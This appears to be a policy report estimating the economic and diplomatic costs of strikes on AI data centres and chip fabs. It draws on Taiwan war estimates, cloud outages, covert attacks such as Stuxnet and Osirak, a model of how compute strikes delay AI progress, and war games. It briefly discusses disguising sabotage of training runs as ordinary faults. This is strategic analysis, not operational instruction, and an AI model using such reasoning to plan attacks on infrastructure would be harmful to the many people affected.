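Bloomberg's estimate of China's loss from a war has changed the most since 2024, when it was 16.7%. The war would also hurt many third countries more than it would hurt the United States. Bloomberg puts the loss at 23% of GDP for South Korea, 14.7% for Japan, 10.9% for the European Union, 8% for India and 6.1% for Britain. Based on shares of world GDP, the United States, China and Taiwan would together lose a little over $4 trillion of the $10.6 trillion total. Third countries would bear the other $6 trillion or so, nearly 60%, although Bloomberg assumes that some of them would impose tariffs on China. In the blockade, third countries would bear a little over half of the loss.

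These figures depend heavily on how long factories can manage without missing chips. Bloomberg assumes that output in industries that use chips falls in step with chip supply. If every such industry stopped, the war would cost more than 15% of world GDP, but companies with large stockpiles would lose less. A confidential 2022 report for the American chip industry estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut US output by 11%, according to a New York Times investigation in The Spokesman-Review. That is more than three times Bloomberg's blockade figure, but outsiders cannot examine the report's assumptions. The best real comparison is the 2021 shortage, when average car production fell by about 13% in Europe and nearly 20% in Germany, according to Rhodium, even though Taiwan's fabs kept running.

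A strike could do less damage than a blockade or much more. If missiles hit only the most advanced fabs, makers of cars and washing machines could still get most of the older chips they use. But a wrecked fab takes years to replace, and TSMC has few rivals that could take over its orders. In Bloomberg's blockade scenario, the fabs remain standing, so exports can restart within months of the blockade's end.

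China would hurt itself by attacking Taiwan's fabs to deprive American companies of chips, since it would lose almost three times as large a share of GDP as the United States in the blockade. An American strike on Chinese fabs would cause less direct damage abroad, because SMIC has only a small share of contract chipmaking and Chinese companies buy most of its advanced chips. The risk to other countries would come from Beijing's response, because China has 32% of the world's capacity for older types of chip. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, China blocked exports of the simple chips that Nexperia packages in China. Within weeks, Honda had to stop production at a plant in Mexico.

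### Estimates for large cloud failures

Accidents give a rough idea of what a cloud region is worth to its customers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), from Parametrix, which insures against cloud failures, put the loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Insurance would cover only 10 to 20% of it.

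Amazon's cloud region in Northern Virginia failed on 20 October 2025. The worst of the outage lasted about two and a half hours, followed by another seven and a half hours of intermittent problems. US companies lost $500 million to $650 million, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025). The outage affected about 70,000 organisations worldwide, and estimates of the insured loss ranged from $38 million to $581 million, according to Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* (2025).

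The longest of the three began on 12 November 2026, when a fault during a network upgrade stopped Microsoft's email and office services. It lasted about 38 hours, 18 of them severe (Howard, 2026, *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*). Insured losses stayed low partly because most customers lost working time, which few policies cover, and found other ways to work. A Portuguese citizens' group estimated the loss to Portugal's economy at €25 million to €180 million, with a central figure of about €75 million. The estimate's author acknowledged that this was small relative to annual GDP (Martins, 2026, *Apagão do Microsoft 365*).

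People noticed the outage far more than one would expect from those sums. *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Breese, 2026) reports that some British hospitals cancelled operations, including caesareans, and courts postponed trials. At a German hotel, a monitoring system detected too much chlorine in the pool, but its email warning never arrived, and five people went to hospital, according to *Email stopped for a day* (Heaton, 2026). Lost email can therefore cause physical harm, even though the outage damaged no equipment.

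Insurers have also estimated what hypothetical cloud failures would cost.

| Scenario | Who loses | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Northern Virginia region down for 24 hours | Fortune 500 | $3.4 billion |
| The same region down for 48 hours | Fortune 500 | $7.8 billion |
| Several Amazon regions down for 48 hours | Fortune 500 | $20.2 billion |
| Northern Virginia down for 24 hours | British companies | £650 million |
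| Amazon's Dublin region down for 24 hours | British companies | £1 billion |
| A top cloud provider down for at least three days | All US businesses | $15 billion |

The first three figures come from Parametrix's *Fortune 500 vulnerable to cloud risks, could suffer losses over $20 billion* (2023). The British figures come from a July 2026 study by Parametrix and the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades cyber incidents. Those figures leave out knock-on effects on suppliers and customers, according to CIR Magazine's *Cloud outage could cost UK firms £1bn, report warns*. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published the last figure in 2018 with the modelling firm AIR. British companies would lose more from a strike on Dublin than from one on Virginia, so an attack on an American company's buildings in Ireland could harm Britain more than an attack on the United States.

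### Scaling an outage to a strike

If an attacker destroyed Amazon's entire Northern Virginia region, the Fortune 500 would lose $3.9 billion a day, based on Parametrix's 48-hour figure. In the Lloyd's scenario, the thousand largest US companies bore 37% of the losses. If the Fortune 500 bore the same share here, US businesses of every size would lose about $10.5 billion a day in total. Customers would rebuild elsewhere. If they did so at a steady rate over two weeks, half of them would be offline on average, which is equivalent to seven days of complete failure.

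7 × $3.9 billion ÷ 0.37 ≈ $74 billion

That is about 0.25% of American GDP. British companies would lose £650 million (about $0.85 billion) a day, for a total of about $5.9 billion, or 0.15% of Britain's GDP.

An AI site is usually one campus, not a whole region, and the effect of its loss on outsiders depends on what the site does. The customer shares in this table are invented.

| Site destroyed | Share of the region's customers who depend on it | Loss to US businesses | Loss to British businesses |
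|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly trains models | Almost none | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Serves AI models to users | 5% | $3.7 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Hosts ordinary cloud customers | 20% | $15 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Whole region | 100% | $74 billion | $5.9 billion |

Real outages suggest that these loss estimates are too high. At the model's daily rate, a ten-hour outage in Northern Virginia should have cost the Fortune 500 about $1.6 billion. The October 2025 outage there cost US companies less than half of that, partly because the failure was only partial for most of those ten hours. The Lloyd's figure implies losses of at most $5 billion a day, which would reduce the $74 billion estimate to $35 billion.

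The Virginia outage left every machine intact, whereas a bombed site would not come back. Some data would be lost permanently, as happened to Amazon customers in the Gulf in 2026, and displaced customers would compete for spare capacity. Small sites can also matter more than their size suggests. *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (Neely, 2026) reports that a power failure in one Google zone in London on 20 October 2026 disrupted banks, courts and the payment app Revolut. Neely notes that Monzo, another app-based bank, had built a completely separate backup for this kind of failure.

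The destruction of a training site would mainly hurt its owner, who would lose chips worth billions of dollars and months of work. Outsiders might still be affected. With TSMC's advanced lines full, an owner replacing several hundred thousand chips would delay other buyers' orders. Share prices would also fall. Bloomberg puts the combined market value of TSMC's ten largest customers at $14 trillion, so a 10% drop would erase $1.4 trillion, some of it belonging to foreign pension funds. That drop could easily exceed all the losses in the table, though share prices, unlike a destroyed site, can recover quickly.

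Third countries would lose far more from a strike on an American cloud region than from one on a Chinese site, because few companies outside China keep their systems in China. Even the destruction of a whole American region would cost Britain only about a fortieth of what Bloomberg expects Britain to lose in a war over Taiwan. An attacker that wanted to limit the harm to third countries would make avoiding chip fabs its first priority.

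### Whether shared losses lead to punishment

A government whose companies have lost money because of a strike can quantify the damage, and its car makers and banks will press it to respond. If a strike on Taiwan's fabs cost South Korea or Germany several per cent of GDP, their ministers would find it hard to dismiss the attack as a dispute between other countries.

Countries hurt by a conflict don't always penalise the state that started it. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz hurt dozens of countries, but no third country penalised the United States, because most governments blamed Iran. An attacker that bombed a chip fab could not shift the blame this way, but an American president who bombed Chinese data centres might be able to if Beijing then cut off exports to everyone.

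Penalizing the United States for a strike could hurt third countries more than the strike itself did. After the Microsoft outage, opposition politicians in Britain demanded a plan to stop relying on a few American companies. Breese reports that as many as 99% of British civil servants use Microsoft for communications. Taylor Gese of the Future of Technology Institute, a European think tank that wants governments to buy from more suppliers, told her it would be "totally impossible" to quit Microsoft and Amazon at once. A government in that position could still expel diplomats or vote against the United States, but it would be reluctant to impose sanctions that might leave its hospitals without email.

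The United States also has some control over these services. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after Washington sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not cut off the court itself, which later decided to switch to German software. Washington can refuse export licences for Nvidia's chips, and a country building its own AI industry would not want to lose its place in the queue for them.

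#### The energy parallel

In 2014 the European Union got about a third of its gas from Russia, and it left gas out of its sanctions over Ukraine. Britain and France also protected their own interests. A British briefing paper photographed outside Downing Street that March advised against closing London's financial centre to Russians. The EU arms embargo in July covered only new contracts, which exempted France's €1.2 billion sale of two Mistral warships to Russia. France cancelled the sale a year later under pressure from its allies and refunded most of the money.

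The ministers who punished Russia in 2014 each steered the penalties away from their own country's most exposed industry. After a strike on AI facilities, ministers would probably do the same, penalizing the attacker's arms makers and officials but sparing its cloud companies. The protection that dependence gives can also run out. Russia's share of EU gas imports fell from about 45% in 2021 to about 19% in 2024, after Europe paid high prices for gas from elsewhere. Norway and American exporters were able to replace much of the Russian gas. Buyers of the most advanced chips have no comparable alternative, so dependence on American chip designers and cloud companies would probably protect Washington for longer than dependence on gas protected Moscow.

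Governments that did not dare impose sanctions could still impose a slower cost by buying elsewhere over the next decade. France has already built La Suite, an open-source set of office tools for its public servants. Britain has put £500 million into a fund for domestic AI, but Breese quotes a researcher who thinks British technology is not yet good enough to replace the American products.

#### Dependence on China

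Few foreign governments run on Chinese cloud services, so China's protection would come from trade instead. Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* describes its economy as ten times the size of Russia's and far more integrated into world trade and finance. In June 2023 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and Rhodium Group estimated that severe G7 sanctions on China in a Taiwan crisis could disrupt more than $3 trillion in trade and financial flows. Magnier, reporting on the study for the South China Morning Post, called this a $3 trillion toll on the world economy, which overstates the loss because much of a disrupted flow can move elsewhere or resume later. He also reported that Western countries would struggle to coordinate a response.

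A conflict could cost China heavily even if sanctions did not. *Scared Strait*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argued that "the conflict is the sanction", because the reaction in financial markets would be much larger than the effect of financial sanctions, at least at first. Investors could react similarly to an American attack on China and sell American technology shares, regardless of who was in the right.

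### Retaliation through trade

The target can also retaliate through trade. China's best tool is its control of rare earths. According to the International Energy Agency, China refined about 91% of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024 and made about 94% of the strongest permanent magnets. Its magnet exports earn only about $3 billion a year, so an embargo would cost China little.

In April 2025, in response to President Trump's tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Its magnet exports that May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. The Ford plant in Chicago closed for a week, Suzuki stopped making one of its small cars in Japan, and several European parts makers shut production lines. Although Japan and the EU had not imposed the tariffs, their governments mostly asked Beijing for faster licences and did not retaliate,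 which is further evidence that countries are less likely to punish a supplier they depend on.

On 9 October 2025 China announced much wider controls on rare-earth exports. Some foreign companies would have needed its permission to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, and China would have reviewed case by case any exports for use in advanced chips or in AI with military potential. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks later he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, and China agreed to suspend the new controls for a year. In return the United States cut some of its tariffs and suspended a rule that would have extended its own export controls to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. After an American strike on Chinese soil, Beijing would have much less reason to settle within a month than it did in this dispute over tariffs.

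China also banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users in January 2026, in response to a remark by the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. She had said in November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. If the United States attacked Chinese data centres from bases in Japan, Japan should expect harsher retaliation.

The direct economic damage from a minerals embargo may be small. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that losing all of China's gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would cost the United States $3.4 billion, or about 0.01% of GDP. Rare earths go into far more products, but Bloomberg left them out of its Taiwan estimates, while warning that China would probably ban their export immediately. An embargo would hurt most if fighting continued, since an F-35 fighter contains more than 400 kilograms of rare earths.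 Other suppliers can reduce the problem over several years. Japan cut its reliance on Chinese rare earths from about 90% to about 60% after a dispute with China in 2010.

A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would be a far more expensive response. Bloomberg estimates that it would cost the United States 3.2% of a year's GDP and China 8.9%. A one-in-four chance that China would respond to American bombing this way would therefore add 0.8 percentage points to the first section's hypothetical expected cost of 13.2%. Most of the harm would fall on countries that had taken no part in the strike. They would have reason to be angry with both governments, but would need chips, markets or magnets from at least one of them.

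## Whether the attack stays secret and whether it works

An attacker might hope to escape these penalties by hiding its role, so that no other government has to respond. It might also hope that other governments would forgive an attack that removed a danger. Past attacks on nuclear sites and pipelines give some evidence about both possibilities.

### Three attacks that nobody claimed

When Stuxnet came to light in June 2010, it had probably wrecked about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Iran replaced them within months, and its president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted only to problems with a limited number of machines. No government proposed sanctions on the United States or Israel, and the Security Council tightened its sanctions on Iran that same month. In 2012 the New York Times reported, citing interviews with officials, that the two countries had run the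 operation together, and other governments still took no action against them.

Iran probably retaliated, though. From late 2011 hackers disrupted the websites of dozens of American banks, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, and in 2016 the US Justice Department charged seven Iranians with the attacks. In a leaked 2013 memo, the National Security Agency linked the attacks to Western operations against Iran's nuclear programme.

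On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in the Syrian desert, which American and Israeli intelligence had concluded was a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help. Israel did not acknowledge the raid and used military censorship to keep its newspapers from reporting it. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace, but President Bashar al-Assad said they had hit an unused military building, and his government cleared the wreckage. North Korea was one of the few governments to condemn the raid. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judged that the building had very likely been a reactor, and its board reported Syria to the Security Council. Israel admitted the raid in March 2018, and no government penalised Israel for it.

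The Nord Stream explosions of 26 September 2022 broke three of the four pipes running under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. None of them was delivering gas at the time. NATO called the explosions sabotage and promised a united response to any deliberate attack on its members' infrastructure, and many Western politicians suspected Russia. Russia blamed the United States and Britain. When Russia asked the Security Council for an international inquiry in March 2023, only China and Brazil voted with it, and the other twelve members abstained.

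Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations into the 2022 Nord Stream explosions in 2024 without naming a culprit. German investigators came to suspect a group of Ukrainians, and Italy extradited one of them to Germany in November 2025. A Polish court refused to hand over another, and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the problem with Nord Stream 2 was that it had been built. Ukraine denies ordering the attack. Germany did not retaliate, and it budgeted about €11.5 billion in military aid for Ukraine in 2026.

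### Why governments keep quiet

The political scientist Austin Carson explains this kind of silence in *Secret Wars* (2018). A government that discovers a rival's covert attack often helps to hide it, because publicity would create pressure to retaliate and neither side may want a larger war. His clearest case comes from the Korean War, when Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft. The United States knew, partly from hearing Russian on the radio, and kept it secret. Paul Nitze, a senior State Department official at the time, later explained that the public would have expected the government to do something about it.

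Israel planned for this reaction in 2007. In his memoirs, George W. Bush wrote that the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, wanted total secrecy so that Assad would not feel cornered and forced to retaliate. Assad could deny that he had lost anything important and so avoid looking weak for not retaliating. He also had a motive that is not part of Carson's theory, since complaining about the loss of a secret reactor would have meant admitting it existed.

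Bystander governments have other reasons to stay silent. Some are relieved by the result, as several Arab governments probably were when Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. Others would have to act against a friend if they learned who was responsible, which gave European governments little reason to hurry their investigations of the Nord Stream sabotage.

Carson argues that secrecy benefits the attacker mainly by lowering the risk of war. In the first section's invented example, the expected cost was 13.2% of a year's national income, and war accounted for 10 points of that. If secrecy cut the chance of war from 5% to 2.5%, it would save about 5 points, twice as much as avoiding all the broad sanctions and lost bases. But most of Carson's cases are interventions in other countries' wars, and a government may find it much harder to ignore the destruction of a prized project on its own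 soil.

### When someone names the attacker

Identifying the attacker makes punishment possible, but other governments may still choose not to punish it. French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour in July 1985, killing a photographer. New Zealand's police caught two of them within days, and France admitted responsibility that September. None of France's allies imposed sanctions, and France obstructed New Zealand's exports during the dispute. Under a 1986 settlement, France apologised and paid $7 million, and New Zealand transferred the two agents to a French island.

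Libya faced far heavier penalties for the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie in December 1988, which killed 270 people. Investigators took almost three years to accuse two Libyans. The Security Council imposed an air and arms embargo in 1992 and lifted it only in 2003, after Libya agreed to pay the families up to $2.7 billion. The delay did not protect Libya, because Libya had killed hundreds of people from powerful countries and had no powerful ally.

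Secrecy is most useful to a state that others would be willing to punish. It would help the United States less in dealings with third countries than it would help a small state, although both would benefit if the target kept quiet.

#### Could an attack on AI stay secret?

A missile strike on a data centre could not stay secret for long, since neighbours would film the fire and satellite companies would photograph the damage. The attacker might still not admit it, but the target would know who had the weapons and the motive. Sabotage that looked like a software fault or a failed cooling system would be easier to deny. Large training runs also fail because of ordinary faults, so a developer might not realise for months that anyone had interfered.

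The target's ability to keep an attack quiet would depend on its institutions. The Chinese government controls its press and could play down the damage, as Assad did. Since December 2023, American listed companies have had to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The attorney general can delay disclosure on grounds of national security, but only for a limited time. An American president who wanted to keep Chinese sabotage quiet might therefore be unable to. Sabotage of American AI could be more likely to lead to open confrontation than equally damaging sabotage of Chinese AI.

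### Osirak, 1981

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the standard example of a preventive strike that worked. France had sold Iraq the reactor, and Israel believed Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iran had bombed it in September 1980, a week after Iraq invaded, but did little damage and drew almost no foreign criticism, since the two countries were at war. Israel destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before Iraq had loaded its fuel, and killed 11 people.

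The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487 twelve days later. The resolution strongly condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter, said that Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to IAEA inspectors. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, had negotiated the text with Iraq's foreign minister and kept sanctions out of it. Israel neither paid Iraq nor admitted the inspectors. Iraq, which was at war with Iran, did not retaliate.

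After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, the United States held back four F-16 fighters that Israel was due to receive. It extended the delay to more aircraft after Israel bombed Beirut in July, then lifted the hold in August, about ten weeks after the raid. In September 1982 the IAEA's general conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, and the United States walked out and suspended its participation in the agency for several months. By then the United States, Israel's most important ally, had gone from condemning the raid to defending Israel against the consequences.

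A decade later, after American forces had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney openly approved of the strike. He gave David Ivry, who had commanded Israel's air force in 1981, a satellite photograph of the ruined reactor, with an inscription thanking him for making "our job much easier in Desert Storm".

#### What happened to Iraq's programme

As the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* points out, the raid achieved Israel's stated aim of destroying the reactor before it started up. The raid's effect on Iraq's chances of getting a bomb is harder to determine.

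In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to argue that the attack had mixed effects. Iraq had no secret weapons programme before the raid, and the raid led it to start one. The raid also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium. The secret programme was very inefficient, but by 1991 it had still brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said the programme grew from 400 staff and $400 million to 7,000 staff and $10 billion. Former colleagues have disputed much of what Hamza said, so his figures are better evidence that the programme grew than of how much it grew.

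Dan Reiter, a political scientist at Emory University, also challenged the view that the raid succeeded in a 2004 policy brief, *The Osiraq Myth*, which the academic blog Duck of Minerva summarised. Defenders of the raid reply that the reactor could have given Saddam a quicker route to a bomb, and that the delay lasted until he made the mistake of invading Kuwait. Both sides may be partly right, since the raid delayed one route and strengthened Saddam's determination to find another. Israel could not have known in 1981 that an American-led war would interrupt the second route ten years later.

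#### Other attacks on nuclear sites

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann examined attacks on nuclear facilities since the Second World War. They found that some attacks had delayed the target's programme, but that later attackers might struggle to repeat those successes. Most of the attacks took place during wars that had started for other reasons, so few resemble a peacetime raid on a rival's AI project.

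In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann surveyed cases in which governments bombed or considered bombing nuclear sites, and noted that actual attacks are relatively rare. In a 2010 statistical study, he and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack, or to consider it, when the two countries had fought before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies conflicted. Governments may therefore have chosen targets based more on how much they feared them than on whether an attack would work.

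*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, adds that a strike can force a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. It says these problems are likely to be worse with countries whose nuclear technology is already advanced. China and the United States are the most advanced countries in AI, so the comparison with Iraq in 1981 probably makes a strike on either look more effective than it would be.

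### Iran's nuclear programme after the strikes

The strikes on Iran were a harder test, because Iran knew far more about enrichment in 2025 than Iraq did in 1981. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collects the first assessments of how long the June 2025 attack would delay the program, which ranged from a few months to many years. The last row of this table comes from a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026).

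| Who | When | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | June 2025 | Programme "obliterated" |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | June 2025 | Set back by "maybe a few months" |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | June 2025 | Iran could resume enrichment in months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | Set back by many years |
| Pentagon | July 2025 | Set back by one to two years |
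| US intelligence agencies | Reported in May 2026 | Time needed for a bomb up from 3–6 months to 9–12 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Rebuilding three large plants would take years, but a smaller plant could start enriching within months. The intelligence agencies estimated that the bombing added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb if it decided to.

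Independent estimates vary too. In September 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group led by the former inspector David Albright, concluded that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the plants concerned, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). But the main uncertainty was always about material and machines elsewhere. Before the strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In August 2026, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* cited the institute's estimate that 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kilograms may be at the Fordow plant.

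The American estimate did not change in the first two months of the much larger war of 2026. American forces mostly hit conventional military targets, and few nuclear targets remained that they could easily destroy. The institute was more positive that May, according to Vilches Arguello (2026), in *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*. It judged that wrecked facilities and the deaths of key personnel were a major setback to Iran's weapons work. Albright thinks the killing of scientists made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. He told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed", but that know-how can be destroyed.

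#### Less to see than before

The bombing also left other governments knowing much less about the programme. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel attacked that day. By November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) describes a near-total loss of monitoring and reports that the agency stopped all verification in Iran after 28 February.

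Iran appears to be moving underground, as the Belfer brief would predict. Satellite images show more construction in 2026 than in any earlier year at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz (Bermudez 2026, *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*). Israel and the United States believe that Iran has moved thousands of centrifuges there, but nobody has confirmed this. Croucher (2026), in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, argues that this uncertainty protects Iran better than the mountain's granite does, because an attacker could never be sure that it had succeeded, and each new strike would raise the question again.

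Other governments have blamed Iran for the halt in inspections more than they have blamed the countries that bombed it. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026).

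### How long a strike would delay AI

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how far attacks on compute would set back a rival's progress towards superintelligence. It starts with the effective compute a developer would need to reach a given milestone. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as chips, so halving the computing needed for a task doubles a developer's effective compute. The model combines this requirement with a forecast of the world's AI chips, estimates of the American and Chinese shares, and a forecast of how fast research improves algorithms. It then removes a percentage of one country's chips on a chosen date and compares the new timeline with the original.

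No attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than about three years in any of the model's scenarios, and the model's author suggests one to five years as a general range. Destroying even 90% of a country's existing chips made little difference on its own, because the number of new chips grew every year. Longer delays required wider attacks, or attacks that continued as the target rebuilt. The author expects that even the shorter delays would take strikes on several dozen sites, too many for an attacker to pass off as accidents.

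#### Pooling what survives

The target's government could also give most of the country's surviving chips to the leading AI company and tell it to do only research. In normal times, many companies share a country's AI chips and use a large part of them to serve customers. The model assumes that the leading company would get 90% of the surviving chips and 90% of all chips built later.

Suppose that the leading company starts with a quarter of the country's AI chips (an invented figure) and uses 37% of them (the model's figure) to serve customers. That leaves about 16% of the national total for research. An attack then destroys 80% of the country's chips, and the government gives the company 90% of the rest. The company now has 18% of the original total for research, slightly more than before the attack.

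In the model, pooling nearly cancelled the delay from a medium-sized attack. After the lightest attacks, the leading company sometimes ended up ahead of where it would have been in peacetime. A strike could therefore spur a rival's AI project, as the raid on Osirak spurred Iraq's bomb project, by giving the government a reason to take control of it and pour in resources.

#### Weak points in the model

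The model assumes that the target keeps racing and can pay for it. The author admits that investors and insurers would probably stop funding new data centres that might be bombed, in which case the government would have to pay. A war would also disrupt power, trade and chip supplies, which would lengthen the delay. Pooling the surviving chips would also be harder in practice than in theory, because they would be of different types and in different places, and companies would have to hand over machines that their customers rely on.

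Other assumptions make the estimated delays too long. The model assumes that an attack destroys a given share of the chips, without assessing whether the attacker could do this against a nuclear power's air defences. It covers only attacks on compute, so it doesn't estimate the effect of losing researchers or power plants. Its figures for China rest on sparse data, and all its results depend on forecasts of how AI will speed up its own development. If that happens faster than the model assumes, losing a given number of chips would delay the target less.

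A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a developer left with a tenth of its chips could match its old models in about two years without buying more. In practice it would take longer, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

The author also thinks a Chinese strike on American compute would be nearly infeasible, because China would have more sites to hit and less ability to reach them. If so, China, which is behind in AI and has more to fear, is also less able to delay its rival by force.

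#### Copies

Enriched uranium can't be copied, so Iran would lose whatever an attack destroyed. An AI company expecting an attack could keep copies of its models abroad or on an army base. Several Chinese developers already publish the files of their best models for anyone to download. The methods for training the next model are even harder to destroy, because they exist in code, in published papers and in the heads of researchers who change jobs.

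Even if a model has been copied, a government would need a great many chips to have millions of copies work on weapons or research. A strike could cut the number of copies running for a year or two. But the attacker could not show the world that the threat was gone, and would know even less about what had survived than the IAEA does at Isfahan.

### Whether success lowers the cost

Other governments react within days, often before anyone knows whether an attack has worked. The Security Council condemned Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor in twelve days, even though the raid had plainly destroyed the reactor. In June 2025 NATO's leaders met while American agencies were still arguing about the damage to Iran, and the leaders' statements did not depend on how much damage had been done. The first penalties depend on who attacked whom and what else the attack hit.

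Whether the strike succeeds matters more to how long the costs last. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it had no reason to bomb it again, and the affair was largely over in two years. The June 2025 strikes on Iran left its enriched uranium unaccounted for, and when Trump went to war with Iran eight months later, one of the reasons he gave was to stop it from getting a bomb. The international cost of that war was far higher than that of the June strikes.

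A successful strike can also do harm that appears only later. When Cheney signed the photograph in June 1991, UN inspectors were just beginning to uncover the secret enrichment programme that the raid had prompted. American intelligence agencies had missed most of it and became determined not to underestimate Iraq again, which was one reason they overestimated its weapons before the 2003 invasion. The raid on Osirak pushed Iraq's work out of the inspectors' sight, though it cannot fairly be blamed for the whole Iraq war.

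If a strike on AI facilities worked as well as the compute model allows, it would delay the rival by about three years, and the attacker would then have to decide whether to strike again. Holding a rival back for twelve years would take about four strikes. If each strike carried the 5% chance of war in the invented example, the chance of at least one war would be about 19%, and war alone would add 37% of a year's national income to the expected cost, compared with 10% for a single strike. The risk would probably rise with each attack, because the target would have had time to prepare its response. Croucher reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies considers it unsustainable to bomb Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, every few months.

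#### A visible failure

Israel's attack on Doha in September 2025 shows how failure can add to the diplomatic damage from a strike. Israel bombed a building where Hamas leaders were meeting to discuss a ceasefire in Gaza. It killed five Hamas members and a Qatari security officer, but apparently none of the senior leaders it was targeting. Two days later all 15 members of the Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack in a statement that did not name Israel. Before the end of the month Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had apologised to Qatar in a phone call from the White House, and Trump soon promised to defend Qatar against any further attack. Qatar is an American ally and would have been angry even if the strike had succeeded. But Israel did not kill the leaders whose deaths might have made up for some of the damage, and it lost the chance to try again.

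A government whose strike on a rival's AI visibly failed would be in a worse position, because it would have made an enemy of a state that still had its models, its researchers and perhaps most of its effective compute. If the site turned out to have trained nothing dangerous, third countries would distrust the attacker's next warning, as they came to distrust American warnings about Iraq's weapons after 2003. The rival would also have a strong argument for hiding its work and refusing inspections. Governments that had been willing to overlook one attack would have to consider how many more were coming and whether to keep letting the attacker use their bases.

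## Expected costs worked through for five scenarios

The evidence from Iraq, Ukraine, Iran and the Gulf supports rough cost estimates for five kinds of attack. The United States could secretly sabotage a Chinese training project and later be exposed, or openly fire missiles at Chinese data centres. China could attack American AI capacity in a third country, or it could attack Taiwan's fabs. A great power could bomb the AI site of a small, isolated state, either alone or in a coalition with a legal mandate. The probabilities and totals below are illustrations, not forecasts. Each is based on a precedent or an earlier estimate, but other numbers would fit the same evidence about as well.

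### What players did in war games

No government is known to have bombed a rival's AI programme to stop it, so the closest thing to direct evidence comes from simulation games. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which they ran between 2020 and 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and big technology companies, which compete to build radically transformative AI. In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader, for example through a Chinese cyber operation against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Many players seemed to feel that cyberattacks broke fewer norms than military force. Players mostly used military force near the end of a game or over Taiwan, and in a few games they used nuclear weapons.

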